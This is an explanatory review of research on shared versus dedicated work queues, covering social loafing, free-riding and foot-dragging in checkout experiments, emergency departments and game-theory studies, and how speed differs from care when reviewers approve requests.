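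The experiments separately varied whether participants working at a virtual supermarket checkout had one shared line or a line for each cashier, and whether they could see the length of the line. The researchers also tried different pay schemes. *The Science of Getting Through a Checkout Line Faster*, a magazine article about the research, reports 729 participants, 248 in a laboratory and the rest online.

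Long, Tong and colleagues (2023) later repeated the task and describe it in detail in *Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”*. Each participant was one of four cashiers, and a computer simulated the other three. Each customer's cart held five items priced from one to five dollars. For ten minutes, the participant set five sliders to the right prices, submitted the cart and moved on to the next. In the parallel arrangement, each simulated customer joined the shortest of the four lines.

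In the original experiment, online participants who were paid a flat fee and could see the lines took a median of 15.6 seconds per cart with parallel lines and 18.0 seconds, about 15% longer, with a shared line. This comparison involved only 113 people and gave a p-value of 0.027, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of line had no effect. Judging from the standard errors, the p-value seems to be one-sided, counting only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual limit for statistical significance.

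This comparison is therefore weak, but there was other evidence. In a regression in the original paper that included other conditions, parallel lines were about 1.5 seconds faster per cart (p < 0.001). The researchers also found a slowdown both in the laboratory and online.

Hiding the length of the line also slowed participants down, but pay schemes that rewarded speed could cancel or even reverse this effect. *Humans Are Not Machines* attributes the results to task interdependence (how much the result depends on other people's work as well as one's own) and the salience of feedback. Rosokha told Purdue University that servers see a single line as a shared task, so some "feel less accountability" and expect others to work faster.

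Salience of feedback is how easily people notice the effect of their own work. A cashier with a visible dedicated line can watch it get shorter after each customer. Hiding the line removes this feedback. Sharing a visible line among four cashiers weakens the feedback, because most of the movement each cashier sees comes from the other three.

The two drivers roughly match the two halves of the problem at the volleyball games, but neither is the same as identifiability. The experiment's software timed each participant's carts, so the researchers could always single out an individual's work. In the flat-fee comparison, participants earned the same amount however many carts they completed, so they could slow down without losing money in either arrangement. The arrangements differed in whether the line seemed to depend on them.

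### Two replications that found no slowdown

Long and colleagues could not reproduce the online result. Their attempt was part of *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023), which repeated ten prominent experiments in the field. They used the original instructions and much of the original code, and ran the experiment twice on Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where the original participants were recruited. Their samples were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as strong as the original.

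| Experiment | Participants | Parallel lines | Shared line | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, online | 113 | 15.63 s | 18.00 s | 0.027 |
| First replication | 246 | 21.72 s | 21.94 s | 0.444 |
| Second replication | 252 | 24.60 s | 24.24 s | 0.430 |

Each time is the median across participants of their individual medians for the second half of the carts. In the two replications combined, the difference was close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about two and a half seconds in either direction. A 15% slowdown would have been about three and a half seconds at this slower pace, so the results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the original. They do not exclude a 10% slowdown, which is about what Wang and Zhou found in the supermarket.

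Of the 329 new participants who finished each run, 63 in the first and 75 in the second did not complete a single cart. Long and colleagues excluded them after consulting the original researchers, whose data contained nobody like this. The exclusion could have hidden part of the effect, because doing nothing while others serve the customers is the most extreme form of loafing. But the numbers in the two arrangements were not very different, 77 in one and 61 in the other over both runs, and including these people would probably not have changed the medians much.

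In *Reflection on the Replication Report for “Humans Are Not Machines”*, Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha (2022) replied that they had "no doubt" about their main result. They pointed out that the new participants were much slower than theirs, perhaps because more people now worked on smartphones or because the marketplace had changed since 2013 and 2014. Age, sex and device type also affected speed differently than in the original study, and these effects differed between the two replications. A later study had used the same task without showing the line, and its participants took 17 to 18 seconds per cart, close to the original times.

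They argue that slower work made the lines longer and that, because people respond to a heavy workload, the difference between shared and dedicated queues may disappear when everyone is very busy. The arithmetic supports the first claim. Customers arrived an average of 5.5 seconds apart, and each simulated cashier took an average of 20 seconds. If the participant took 16 to 18 seconds, the load was about 86% to 88%. At 22 to 24.5 seconds, it was about 93% to 95%, which is high enough to make waits considerably longer, although ten minutes was too short for the lines to reach their full length.

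The second part is a guess made after the result was known. Shunko and colleagues had tested lower loads but not higher ones, and they call for new experiments that compare the two. They also cite the emergency department and supermarket studies as independent support. Both studies support the claim that people work faster with dedicated queues, but they don't establish why. The emergency department assigned patients in rotation, so its physicians had little to gain from loafing.

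In the supermarket, the estimated slowdown also shrank as the line grew, as Shunko and colleagues' explanation would predict. But that trend could easily have been chance, and even if it was real, its cause is unclear. A long visible line could make each server feel more needed or simply remind them how much work is waiting.

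## Ownership or awareness of the workload: a model and two experiments

A dedicated queue gives a server ownership of the waiting items and makes it easier to see how many there are. Either change could make the server work faster. A physician might hurry because the twelve patients waiting are their own, or simply because they can see that twelve patients are waiting. *Queue-length awareness* is how accurately a server knows how much work is waiting.

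If people speed up because they know how much work is waiting, an organisation could keep its shared queue and put a counter on everyone's screen. If they speed up because the items are theirs, it has to assign the items. Mor Armony, Guillaume Roels and Hummy Song studied this question first with a mathematical model of ownership alone and then with experiments that measured both ownership and awareness.

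### A model of servers who care

Armony, Roels and Song (2021), in *Pooling Queues with Strategic Servers*, model servers who choose how fast to work. They use game theory because in a shared queue the best pace for one server depends on the pace of the others. Ownership gives servers two reasons to hurry. A server who feels responsible only for the customer at the desk wants to shorten the time spent serving that customer, while one who also feels responsible for the people in line wants to shorten their wait as well. The researchers deliberately left pay out of the model to study ownership by itself, according to their INSEAD Knowledge article, *When Several Queues Are Better Than One*.

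They find that most of the benefit of pooling disappears. For a given scope of ownership, the average time in the system is almost the same with either kind of queue. The exception is that dedicated queues can be much faster if servers care so little that they choose to work at a high load, and if they care much more about service time than waiting time.

A simplified version of the model shows why this could happen. It is an illustration, not Armony and colleagues' own formula. Take two reviewers who each receive an average of one request every ten minutes, and use ten minutes as the unit of time. Let μ be the number of requests a reviewer can finish per unit of time, so the load is 1/μ. Each reviewer picks the μ that minimises

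μ + a × B + b × W

The first term is the effort of working fast. B is the average number of requests the reviewer has open, which is also the share of time the reviewer is busy. W is the average number of waiting requests the reviewer regards as his or her own, which on a shared line is half the line. The weights a and b measure how much the reviewer cares about B and W. We also assume that reviewers always work fast enough to stop the line from growing without end.

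Suppose the reviewers care only about the request in front of them, so b is zero. With separate lines, B equals 1/μ, and a small increase in speed lowers the reviewer's cost by a/μ² per unit of speed. With a shared line and first-free routing, the same increase lowers it by only a/(μ(μ + 1)), because some of the time saved goes to the colleague. At 50% load, a reviewer on the shared line gets two-thirds of the gain from a separate line. Near full load, the reviewer gets only half.

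Each reviewer speeds up until the gain no longer outweighs the extra effort. This happens at μ² = a with separate lines and at μ(μ + 1) = a with a shared one, so reviewers always choose a slower pace on the shared line. The table gives the resulting time in the system for several weights, including cases where reviewers care as much about waiting as about service.

| Weight on service (a) | Weight on waiting (b) | Separate lines | Shared line |
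|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 17.2 min | 33.9 min |
| 4 | 0 | 10.0 min | 10.9 min |
| 9 | 0 | 5.0 min | 4.7 min |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 20.0 min | 22.0 min |
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 min | 11.6 min |
| 4 | 4 | 5.0 min | 5.9 min |

In the third row, a reviewer with a separate line takes 3.3 minutes per request. If both reviewers kept that pace on a shared line, requests would spend 3.75 minutes in the system instead of 5 minutes. But there is less to gain from working fast on a shared line, so the reviewers slow down to 3.9 minutes per request, which eliminates most of the saving.

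The first row shows the exception that Armony and colleagues describe. Reviewers who care little, and only about the request they have open, work at 63% load with separate lines and 86% with a shared line, and requests take twice as long in the shared line. At a weight of 2, reviewers on the shared line would barely keep up and the wait would grow without limit, while requests in separate lines would still take only 24 minutes.

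This cannot happen when the two weights are equal. Reviewers who mind the wait speed up before the line grows too long, and the shared line is never more than about 18% slower, however little they care. That is still more than the "almost no impact" Armony and colleagues describe, so the simplified version does not match their model exactly.

The differences between rows are mostly larger than those between columns. With a weight of 4 on service, adding an equal weight on waiting roughly halves the time in the system under either arrangement. Armony and colleagues note that switching to dedicated queues may itself widen the scope of ownership to include the people waiting. In the illustration, moving from the shared line in the second row to separate lines in the last would represent that change and cut the time from 10.9 minutes to 5.0. Almost all of that gain comes from caring about more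 people, since splitting the line without any change in ownership would save less than a minute.

### How far the model reaches

The university summaries of this work make a broader case for dedicated queues. NYU Stern's *Can More Lines Really Result in Less Waiting?* states that dedicated queues reduce waiting only where servers feel a high level of ownership. This is nearly the reverse of the condition in the article, where the choice of queue matters most when ownership is low. The confusion is understandable because more ownership does shorten the time in the system. But it does so with either type of queue, and when servers already care a great deal, a dedicated queue can improve little.

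INSEAD Knowledge recommends dedicated queues for knowledge-intensive work, where people can decide how much time each item needs. It contrasts physicians, who have a lot of discretion, with someone who administers a survey of ten yes-or-no questions and cannot take much more or less than five minutes. For routine work like the survey, the article accepts the usual case for pooling. The model requires discretion, since servers who cannot change their pace cannot respond to the queue. But it also predicts that most servers with discretion would get customers through in about the same time with pooled or dedicated queues, so discretion alone is not enough to make dedicated queues faster.

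*Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion*, an earlier paper, models one or two workers who decide when a task is finished. The model does not include ownership, but pooling still helps less than it does with fixed tasks, and adding capacity can even increase congestion.

The model also cannot show that ownership is the reason people behave this way. In *Routing and Staffing when Servers are Strategic* (2014), servers do not care about customers. They choose a pace by weighing the effort of working fast against the idle time it gives them. In the simplified version above, a reviewer who cares only about the open request faces the same choice, because having no request open is the same as being idle. A manager who watched only the pace of work could not tell whether a reviewer wanted to help the customer or take a break.

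Leaving out pay also matters. According to *In This Issue*, a set of summaries of journal articles, Wang, Yang, Cui, Ülkü and Zhou found that strategic servers may speed up in a pool to serve more customers, lowering quality. Their remedy was to pool part of the performance bonuses as well as the work. This objection does not apply to the physicians in the California emergency department, who earned a flat rate, but it would apply to many call centres.

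### Two online experiments

Models like these assume that people feel ownership and derive the consequences. Song and colleagues measured that feeling in two online experiments (2024). Participants worked in a health care setting with either a pooled queue or dedicated queues, and the configuration changed partway through.

The researchers measured ownership as how strongly participants felt that the customers were theirs, and distinguished ownership of the customers in the queue from attention to the one being served. They measured queue-length awareness as how accurately participants could state the number of customers they had.

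After the queue configuration changed, people with dedicated queues worked faster than people with pooled ones, and their work was no worse in quality. This supports the main finding from the emergency department in a setting where a new sepsis campaign or a shortage of ward beds could not have interfered. However, the result is about processing speed, not the total time a customer spends in the system. Whether the extra speed would make up for the idle time that separate queues create depends on how large the gain is and on the load, as in the break-even table for two reviewers.

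The finding on quality is more useful than the hospital's death and return rates, because the researchers could check every participant's work. But nobody's health depended on that work, and people who know that a mistake cannot hurt anyone may trade off speed and care differently from a physician.

Awareness of the workload explained part of the difference in speed. People with dedicated queues were less likely to underestimate their load, and this made them work faster. If twelve customers are waiting in a pool for four servers, each server can expect to serve about three. But those three aren't assigned in advance, so a server can easily underestimate the load by assuming that the others will take most of them.

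Dedicated queues made people feel more ownership of the customers in the queue, but that feeling was associated with slower work, the opposite of what the 2021 model would suggest. Song and colleagues suggest that it may have distracted people from the customer they were serving. The model excludes this possibility because its servers can care about the people waiting without paying less attention to the customer in front of them, so caring can only make them faster.

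### Mediation and suppression

Researchers use *mediation analysis* to split the effect of a change into the routes by which it might work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dedicated queues shorten service by six seconds and raise people's awareness score by two points. Suppose also that people with one more point of awareness work two seconds faster when everything else is the same. Awareness then accounts for four of the six seconds. Because this is only part of the effect, awareness *partially mediates* it.

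Suppose dedicated queues also raise the ownership score by one point, and each point of ownership adds one second. This route makes service slower while the overall effect is to make it faster, so ownership *partially suppresses* the effect. Without the rise in ownership, dedicated queues would have saved seven seconds instead of six. The remaining three seconds come from neither awareness nor ownership:

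−4 (awareness) + 1 (ownership) − 3 (everything else) = −6 seconds

Real data would rarely divide so neatly, but the signs match what Song and colleagues found. Awareness was only a partial mediator, so dedicated queues probably sped people up in some other way too, perhaps by making them feel less dispensable or giving them clearer feedback on their progress.

A calculation like this is only as accurate as its estimate of the effect of one point of awareness. An experimenter can assign people to queues at random, so that the two groups are alike in other respects, but doesn't assign their level of awareness. The participants who keep track of the line may be more conscientious people who would have worked faster anyway.

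This can badly distort the estimate of awareness's effect. In the invented example, suppose awareness had no effect on speed, but people who scored a point higher on it were also two seconds faster by temperament. The analysis would still attribute four of the six seconds to awareness. The total of six would be correct, because it comes from comparing the groups.

Working faster could also make workers more aware of their workload, because a fast worker keeps the line short and a short line is easier to count. This could explain some of the link between awareness and speed unless the researchers measure awareness before the work it is supposed to explain. A worker's own line is also usually shorter than one shared by several servers, so it is easier to count even if the worker pays no more attention to it.

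The link between ownership and slower work has a similar problem. Someone who takes the job seriously may feel responsible for everyone in the queue and also spend longer on each case. Ownership and slower work would then appear together in the data even if thinking about the queue distracted nobody. Song and colleagues say only that ownership *may* distract. The alternative explanation would be better news for anyone who worries about care, since the extra time would be going to the customer.

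The two measures may also overlap. On a dedicated line, "your customers" are the people in the line, but on a shared line they are only the people the server counts as their own. A participant who gave too low a number might have misjudged the length of the line, or might have known the length but felt that few of the people in it were their customers. In the second case, a lack of ownership would be recorded as a lack of awareness.

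Researchers could avoid most of these problems by controlling awareness directly. They could show some people on shared lines and some on dedicated lines how many items to expect, and hide this from the rest. If awareness causes the speed-up, the display should make people on the shared line almost as fast as those on dedicated lines. *Humans Are Not Machines* comes closest to this design, because the researchers decided who could see the line. This makes it better evidence of cause and effect, but a visible line also gives people feedback on their own work, so the experiment doesn't isolate awareness either.

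### What stayed after the switch

A further clue, which does not depend on the same calculation, comes from people who moved from a dedicated queue to a pooled one. They kept working fast and kept a more accurate idea of their workload, but their stronger feeling of ownership did not last.

These people stayed fast even as their ownership of the waiting customers faded, so ownership cannot have been the reason. Awareness of the workload is a better candidate because it lasted as long as the speed did.

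Habit is another possible explanation, since people who have settled into a quick routine may keep working quickly and counting the line whatever the queue looks like. The first queue would then have set both their pace and their attention to the line, without one causing the other. The switch is therefore stronger evidence against ownership than for awareness.

It also matters for testing queues in a real workplace. If a team switches from dedicated queues to a pooled one, the staff may stay fast for a while, and a short trial would then make pooling look harmless. The experiments do not show how the pace would change over months, or as people join who have never had their own queue.

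### The emergency department reconsidered

The California reform gave physicians ownership of waiting patients and a list of them at the same time. Song and colleagues credited ownership with the shorter stays, but the experiments make it more likely that the list also contributed. The physicians' accounts fit either explanation, since "twelve patients are waiting for me" mentions both how many patients are waiting and whose they are.

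The 2021 model does not easily support ownership as the explanation for the faster treatment in this department. In the simplified version, a reviewer on a shared line slows down because some of the time saved by working fast goes to a colleague, and the department's fixed rotation largely prevented that. The model would have to rely instead on physicians starting to care about patients who were still waiting, but in the experiments that kind of caring went with slower work.

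Thinking about the next case only distracts a participant who handles one case at a time. It might still have helped physicians, because remembering that someone is waiting could prompt a physician with several patients in progress to follow up on a laboratory result. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that ownership alone made the physicians faster, but they don't rule out that ownership mattered when physicians could do something about the wait.

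A reviewer who opens, reads and answers one request at a time works more like the participants than like the physicians. For such a reviewer, the experiments give more reason to show how much work is waiting than to expect a feeling of ownership to speed up the work. They also raise the possibility that a long list of one's own requests distracts from the one on the screen, although quality did not suffer in the experiments.

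## Free-riding as a deliberate choice

People may loaf without noticing it, but *free-riding* is deliberate. A free-rider slows down because colleagues will then do more of the work. Song and colleagues similarly separate social loafing from *moral hazard*, the economists' term for taking more risk or less care because someone else bears the consequences.

It is hard to tell from pace alone whether a worker is free-riding. But a free-rider should slow down most when there is the most work to avoid, and should stop working slowly when it no longer benefits them.

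### What slow work earns under each routing rule

Suppose reviewers A and B start the day with 30 requests and can go home when they have nothing left to answer. A reviewer takes ten minutes per request when working fast and fifteen when working slowly. Both reviewers earn a flat wage. A reviewer loses one point for the effort of answering each request and another point for each half hour at work.

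If A and B both work fast, each answers 15 requests in two and a half hours and loses 20 points. If A works slowly under first-free routing, A answers only 12 requests and B answers 18. Both finish after three hours, so A loses 18 points and B loses 24.

| Pace | First-free: cost to A | First-free: cost to B | Round-robin: cost to A | Round-robin: cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fast | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
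| A slow, B fast | 18 | 24 | 22.5 | 20 |
| A fast, B slow | 24 | 18 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Both slow | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Under first-free routing, A and B each do better by working slowly, whatever the other does. But if both work slowly, each loses 22.5 points over the day, compared with 20 if both work fast. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Under round-robin assignment, A has to answer 15 requests at any pace, so working slowly only makes A go home later. But if the fatigue from working fast took away more than 2.5 extra points a day, A would still choose the slower pace.

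The reward for slowness also depends on how busy the team is. When requests arrive during the day and the line is sometimes empty, speed matters less for who gets the next one. Choi, Ching and Huang, in *Incentive Effects of Common and Separate Queues with Multiple Servers*, give a formula for the share that server 1 handles under first-free routing, where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ₁ and μ₂ are the numbers that the two servers can finish per hour:

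[λμ₁² + μ₁μ₂(μ₁ + μ₂)] / [λ(μ₁ + μ₂)² + 2μ₁μ₂(μ₁ + μ₂ − λ)]

If one reviewer can finish four requests an hour and another can finish six, the slower one handles 47% of requests when two arrive per hour and 40% when 9.6 arrive per hour. A reviewer who wants to avoid work therefore gains most by slowing down when the line is long.

### Payment per item

Gilbert and Weng (1998) made an early argument for separate queues that relies on payment per item. In their model, an agency pays two independent facilities a fixed amount per customer, and each facility decides how fast to work. The agency can either keep one shared line or divide customers between two lines so that the expected time is the same in both.

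A facility that works faster attracts more customers under either arrangement, but it gains more with separate lines. Suppose 9.6 customers arrive per hour and each of two facilities can serve six per hour. By the formulas that Choi and colleagues restate, a facility that raises its capacity slightly gains about 0.36 customers per unit of extra capacity with a shared line and 0.5 with separate lines. Both facilities therefore choose to work faster with separate lines, and customers get through sooner unless extra speed is very expensive.

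This result depends on the agency sending more customers to the faster facility. If it alternated between them, a faster facility would get no extra customers. But a reward for speed doesn't always outweigh the reasons for working slowly, as the supermarket's cashiers showed.

### Foot-dragging in an emergency department

In many emergency departments, a triage nurse decides which physician gets the next patient. If the nurse tries to spread the work evenly, physicians can avoid new patients by looking busy. *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (Chan, 2016) examines this behavior at a large academic hospital. Its emergency department had two areas, Alpha and Bravo, each usually staffed by two physicians.

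In Alpha, the nurse sent patients to the area and the two physicians decided between themselves who would take each one. In Bravo, every bed belonged to one of the physicians, so the nurse chose the physician by choosing the bed. In March 2010, Bravo's physicians began sharing beds and dividing up the patients as in Alpha.

An earlier draft, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians* (2014), covers 380,699 visits over six years. Of the 92 physicians, 75 worked under both systems. Throughout, physicians earned a salary plus a 10% bonus based on the value of the care they billed per hour. Chan used Alpha as the comparison group and measured each stay from the patient's arrival in the area to the discharge order, which excluded time in the waiting room and waits for a ward bed.

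When the physicians divided the patients themselves, stays were 11% to 15% shorter, or 20 to 25 minutes per patient. The 95% confidence interval for the 11% estimate is about 3% to 17%. Because only one area changed, and only once, Chan also looked for similar effects at dates when nothing had happened. The effect of the real change stood out. The hospital put both areas under the nurse-managed system in May 2011, found that this made the department significantly less efficient, and reversed the decision in January 2012. Chan left this period out of the estimates, partly because a third area had opened at the same time.

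Chan attributes nearly all of the difference to *foot-dragging*, or keeping patients longer than necessary to avoid getting new ones. He explains in Stanford Health Policy's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians* that physicians who see a full waiting room know they are more likely to get another patient if they discharge one.

To test this, Chan looked at how stays changed with the number of patients who had arrived in the previous hour and did not yet have a physician. Under the nurse-managed system, each additional arrival lengthened stays by 0.6%. When physicians divided the patients themselves, additional arrivals had no effect. An average of 15.6 patients arrived per hour, so foot-dragging at this rate would lengthen stays by about 9%, close to the whole difference between the systems.

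Crowded laboratories or X-ray rooms probably do not explain the longer stays at busy times, because the two areas shared these facilities and crowding should have slowed both. Physicians also ordered no more tests when they kept patients longer, so they do not seem to have used the time for additional care. It is less certain that foot-dragging explains the whole difference between the systems. Once Chan accounted for it, the remaining difference was close to zero, but with a margin of error of about eight percentage points in either direction.

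### Why the nurse cannot simply pick whoever is free

Chan also sets out the nurse's problem in a model with two physicians who have one patient each. The nurse can see who still has a patient but not who still has work to do. A physician with an easy case keeps the patient longer than necessary by

K(π − ½) / (2T)

K is how much the physician minds getting another patient. T is the length of the period in which the next patient will arrive, so it is short when the department is busy. π is the probability that, when only one of the two physicians has discharged a patient, the nurse gives the new patient to that physician.

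If the nurse always chooses the physician who is free, π is 1 and physicians delay the longest. If the nurse ignores how busy the physicians look, π is ½ and physicians gain nothing by delaying, but half of these new patients go to a physician who is still treating someone else. The nurse does best with a π between these two values. Round-robin assignment, as in the California hospital, also removes the reward for delaying, but it too can send new patients to a physician who is still busy.

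### Colleagues who know who is busy

Physicians who work side by side can see things that the nurse cannot, such as whether a colleague is talking to nurses or whether staff keep going into a patient's room. They can use this knowledge when they divide the patients themselves, so a physician who holds on to a patient who is ready to leave is less likely to fool the others.

Physicians also stalled less when a colleague was present. For two or three hours of some shifts, a physician was alone in an area while others worked elsewhere in the department. During those hours, under the nurse-managed system, each additional arrival lengthened stays by 3%, five times as much as when a colleague was there. An analysis that combined both areas puts the ratio closer to two. The colleague had no say in who got the next patient, so physicians probably stalled less because they didn't want to be seen doing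 it. They stalled even less beside a senior colleague. When only one physician was on duty in the whole department, with nobody to leave patients to, Chan found no stalling.

Foot-dragging in Bravo took a few months to disappear after the change. For about three of those months, the physician with more patients was more likely to get the next one, the reverse of the usual pattern. Chan suggests that physicians noticed when a colleague was stalling and left new patients to that colleague, although this cannot be proven from the data. Later, new patients went to the physician with fewer patients more consistently than they had when the nurse assigned them.

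Sharing also let each physician avoid work in a different way, by waiting for the other to pick up a new patient. Chan uses the term "free-riding" only for this. It doesn't seem to have been a problem, because the time until a physician's first order for a patient did not increase.

A shared arrangement therefore did better in this hospital, while dedicated queues did better in California, but the results are compatible. Bravo's physicians had their own beds before the change, like the California physicians after theirs. However, a nurse chose which of Bravo's physicians got the next patient, so they could lighten their load by looking busy. In California, the rotation prevented this under both systems. Bravo's shared arrangement also involved only two physicians, who worked in the same place and could see each other. A large pool of people who work in different places would be more like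 the nurse-managed system, because nobody would know who was really busy.

Pressure from colleagues can also make people work too fast. Silver (2020), in *Haste or Waste?*, found that emergency physicians who sped up because of the colleagues around them also ordered fewer tests, and that more patients died as a result. Chan found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days, but could rule out only an increase of 0.8 percentage points or more, which is large compared with a death rate of 2%.

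### A shared queue as a repeated game

Colleagues who expect to work together again have another reason not to free-ride, because a colleague they let down can retaliate. Rosokha and Wei study this in *Cooperation in Queueing Systems* (2023), using a game in which two servers share a queue. Two to four orders are waiting in each round. A server completes one order with low effort and can complete two with high effort. Unfinished orders stay in the queue, which holds at most four.

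Pay depends on the pair's total output, so each server receives only part of the benefit of their own effort. Rosokha and Wei explain that a prisoner's dilemma arises when extra effort costs a server more than it earns that server, but less than it earns the pair. The table shows each server's points minus the cost of effort.

| Orders waiting | Both high | One low, one high | Both low | Gain from switching to low while the other stays high |
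|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 each | 25 and 16 | 25 each | 9 |
| 3 | 32 each | 50 and 12 | 25 each | 18 |
| 4 | 48 each | 50 and 12 | 25 each | 2 |

In a single round, a server always earns more points with low effort. If there may be more rounds, the servers can sustain high effort with a *grim trigger*, a strategy of working hard until someone shirks and then never again. While both work hard, they clear every order, so two, three and four orders are equally likely in the next round and the average payoff is 32 points. After someone shirks, both get 25 in every later round, seven points less than if they had kept working hard.

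Let δ be the probability that there is another round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so high effort can last if

7 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ the gain from shirking now

If the servers can see the queue, this has to hold even when three orders are waiting and shirking gains 18 points, which requires a δ of at least 0.72, or about 2.6 expected later rounds. If they can't see it, they can only consider the average gain of 9.7 points, and a δ of 0.58 is enough. Hiding the queue makes cooperation easier because neither server can tell when shirking would gain them the most.

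This helps only servers who are patient or expect a long partnership. With a visible queue, servers can also agree to work hard only when four orders are waiting, when there is little to gain from shirking. A δ of 0.19 is enough for that, so a visible queue should increase effort among servers who will soon part. Even in a long partnership, servers earn more if they can see the queue, because both can take it easy when only two orders are waiting.

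### What the students did

Rosokha and Wei tested these predictions with 280 students, whom a computer paired anonymously for each game. Some students chose their effort knowing how many new orders had arrived, and others found out afterwards. All could see what their partner had done in earlier rounds. The table shows how often students chose high effort in the second half of the games, when they knew the game well.

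| Chance of another round | Expected rounds | High effort, queue visible | High effort, queue hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/6 | 2 | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| 4/6 | 3 | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| 5/6 | 6 | 28.4% | 36.8% |

Students worked harder when they expected the partnership to last. In the two shorter games combined, they worked significantly harder when they could see the queue. In the longest game, effort was higher when the queue was hidden, as predicted, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.33). In a second experiment with different payoffs, effort again rose with the expected length of the partnership. Rosokha and Wei report that the two experiments together support their predictions about visibility.

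In the longest game, when students could see the queue, none worked hard in the first round if only two orders were waiting, but 41% did with three orders and 65% with four. Over all rounds, the rate of high effort with four orders waiting fell to 29%, partly because students retaliated against partners who had shirked. When students couldn't see the queue, about 37% used tit-for-tat, the most common cooperative strategy, in which they copied what their partner did in the previous round.

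The most common strategy overall was to make a low effort every time. Lasting partnerships made free-riding less common, but Rosokha and Wei estimate that about a third of students still made a low effort every time in the longest game, where the theory allows full cooperation.

### Working together again, in view of each other

Both studies suggest that people free-ride less when they can observe one another and expect to keep working together, but each study varied only one of these conditions. Chan compared physicians who had a colleague beside them with physicians who did not. All the physicians worked in the same department and could expect to meet again, so he could not tell how strangers would have behaved. Rosokha and Wei varied how long the partnership would last, but every student could see what their partner had done.

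Another emergency department study supports the point about lasting relationships. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese found that employees worked unpaid overtime to discharge their patients promptly when this helped fellow employees, but not when it helped contractors. They may have expected fellow employees to return the favour, or simply felt more loyal to them.

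## Speed, care and accountability are different things

Most of the research on pooling measured how long people took or how much work they finished. An organisation that relies on overseers also needs to know whether their answers were right. *Care* is the attention a reviewer gives to a request, and it shows in how often the reviewer catches bad requests and approves good ones.

### Two error rates

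A reviewer can approve a bad request or refuse a good one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are bad, and that a reviewer approves ten of the bad ones and refuses 19 of the good ones. The reviewer's error rates are 20% for bad requests and 2% for good ones. A colleague who approves everything unread would be right 95% of the time. The overall share of correct answers can therefore be high even when a reviewer takes no care.

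A reviewer who becomes stricter will pass fewer bad requests but refuse more good ones, and may be no more careful than before. The clearest sign of more care is a fall in one error rate with no rise in the other. If one rate falls and the other rises, whether the result is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Wang, Debo and colleagues (2010), in *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers*, modelled centres that give medical advice by telephone, and found that a greater difference in how serious the two errors are may not lead to a greater difference in their rates. An organisation that fears bad approvals more than needless refusals should therefore check both rates rather than assume that its reviewers err on the safe side.

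To measure care, an organisation has to know the right answers. It can plant test requests whose answers it knows, or have an expert re-examine a random sample. Time is much easier to measure because most computer systems log it. This may be why the California hospital study had precise data on lengths of stay but only rough proxies for quality.

### Time and attention

Speed and care can occur in any combination:

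| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A reviewer who knows the system confirms in 20 seconds that a folder the agent wants to delete holds only temporary files. | A reviewer approves a €50,000 purchase order without opening the invoice. |
| Slow | A reviewer reads several hundred lines of code and runs the tests before approving a change. | A reviewer leaves a request open for fifteen minutes while answering email, then approves it unread. |

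The studies already described vary in the same way. In Chan's study, the foot-dragging physicians were slower but no more thorough. The hurried physicians in Silver's study were faster and less thorough. In Song's study, dedicated queues made online participants faster without reducing quality.

A made-up example shows how far time and care can come apart. Suppose that a reviewer who attends to a bad request for t minutes catches it with probability 1 − exp(−t/4). This means that each further minute of attention has a 22% chance of revealing a problem that the reviewer has missed so far. Ten minutes of attention miss 82 bad requests in 1,000, and eight minutes miss 135. Now suppose that reviewers took ten minutes per request with separate lines and take eleven on a shared one:

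| Queue | Time the request is open | Time spent attending to it | Bad requests missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10 min | 10 min | 82 |
| Shared | 11 min | 11 min | 64 |
| Shared | 11 min | 10 min | 82 |
| Shared | 11 min | 8 min | 135 |

A researcher with only the time logs would see the same 10% slowdown in each of the last three rows. But care improves in the first of them, stays the same in the second and gets worse in the third.

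Real work can also slow down and become less thorough at the same time. *Doctors Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) studied a hospital emergency department and found that common tasks, such as collecting laboratory specimens, took longer when the department was crowded. Staff also changed their clinical behaviour to get patients through faster. Both effects change how long a patient stays, so length of stay is a poor guide to how much attention the patient received.

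Differences in care are also harder to detect than differences in time. An organisation would need about 530 bad requests under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 82 in 1,000 from one of 135 in 1,000. If 5% of requests are bad, each arrangement would have to handle more than 10,000 requests, unless the organisation plants extra bad ones as tests.

### Models in which quality takes time

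In some work, spending longer produces a better result. *Quality–Speed Conundrum* (Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan, 2011) defines *customer-intensive services* as those whose value to the customer rises with the time the provider spends. More time for one customer also means a longer wait for the others, so the provider has to balance the two. In the paper's model, providers become slower and charge more as the number of competitors grows, whereas in most models of competition between service providers, more competitors make everyone faster. A likely reason for the slowdown is that each provider has fewer customers and can compete by giving them more time.

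By contrast, *Does haste always make waste* (2018) describes *speed-intensive* services, in which a prompt response is the main part of quality, so doing more work and doing it well should go together. Help requests require both speed and care. A correct answer is worth little if it arrives after the agent's action can no longer be undone, but quickly approving a harmful action is worse than slowly refusing it.

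Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, study when a diagnostician should stop testing and decide. Each test is imperfect and delays everyone in line. The best rule is to keep testing while the probability that the customer has the condition lies within a range, and decide once it leaves that range. The range should narrow as the line grows, so the diagnostician decides on less evidence.

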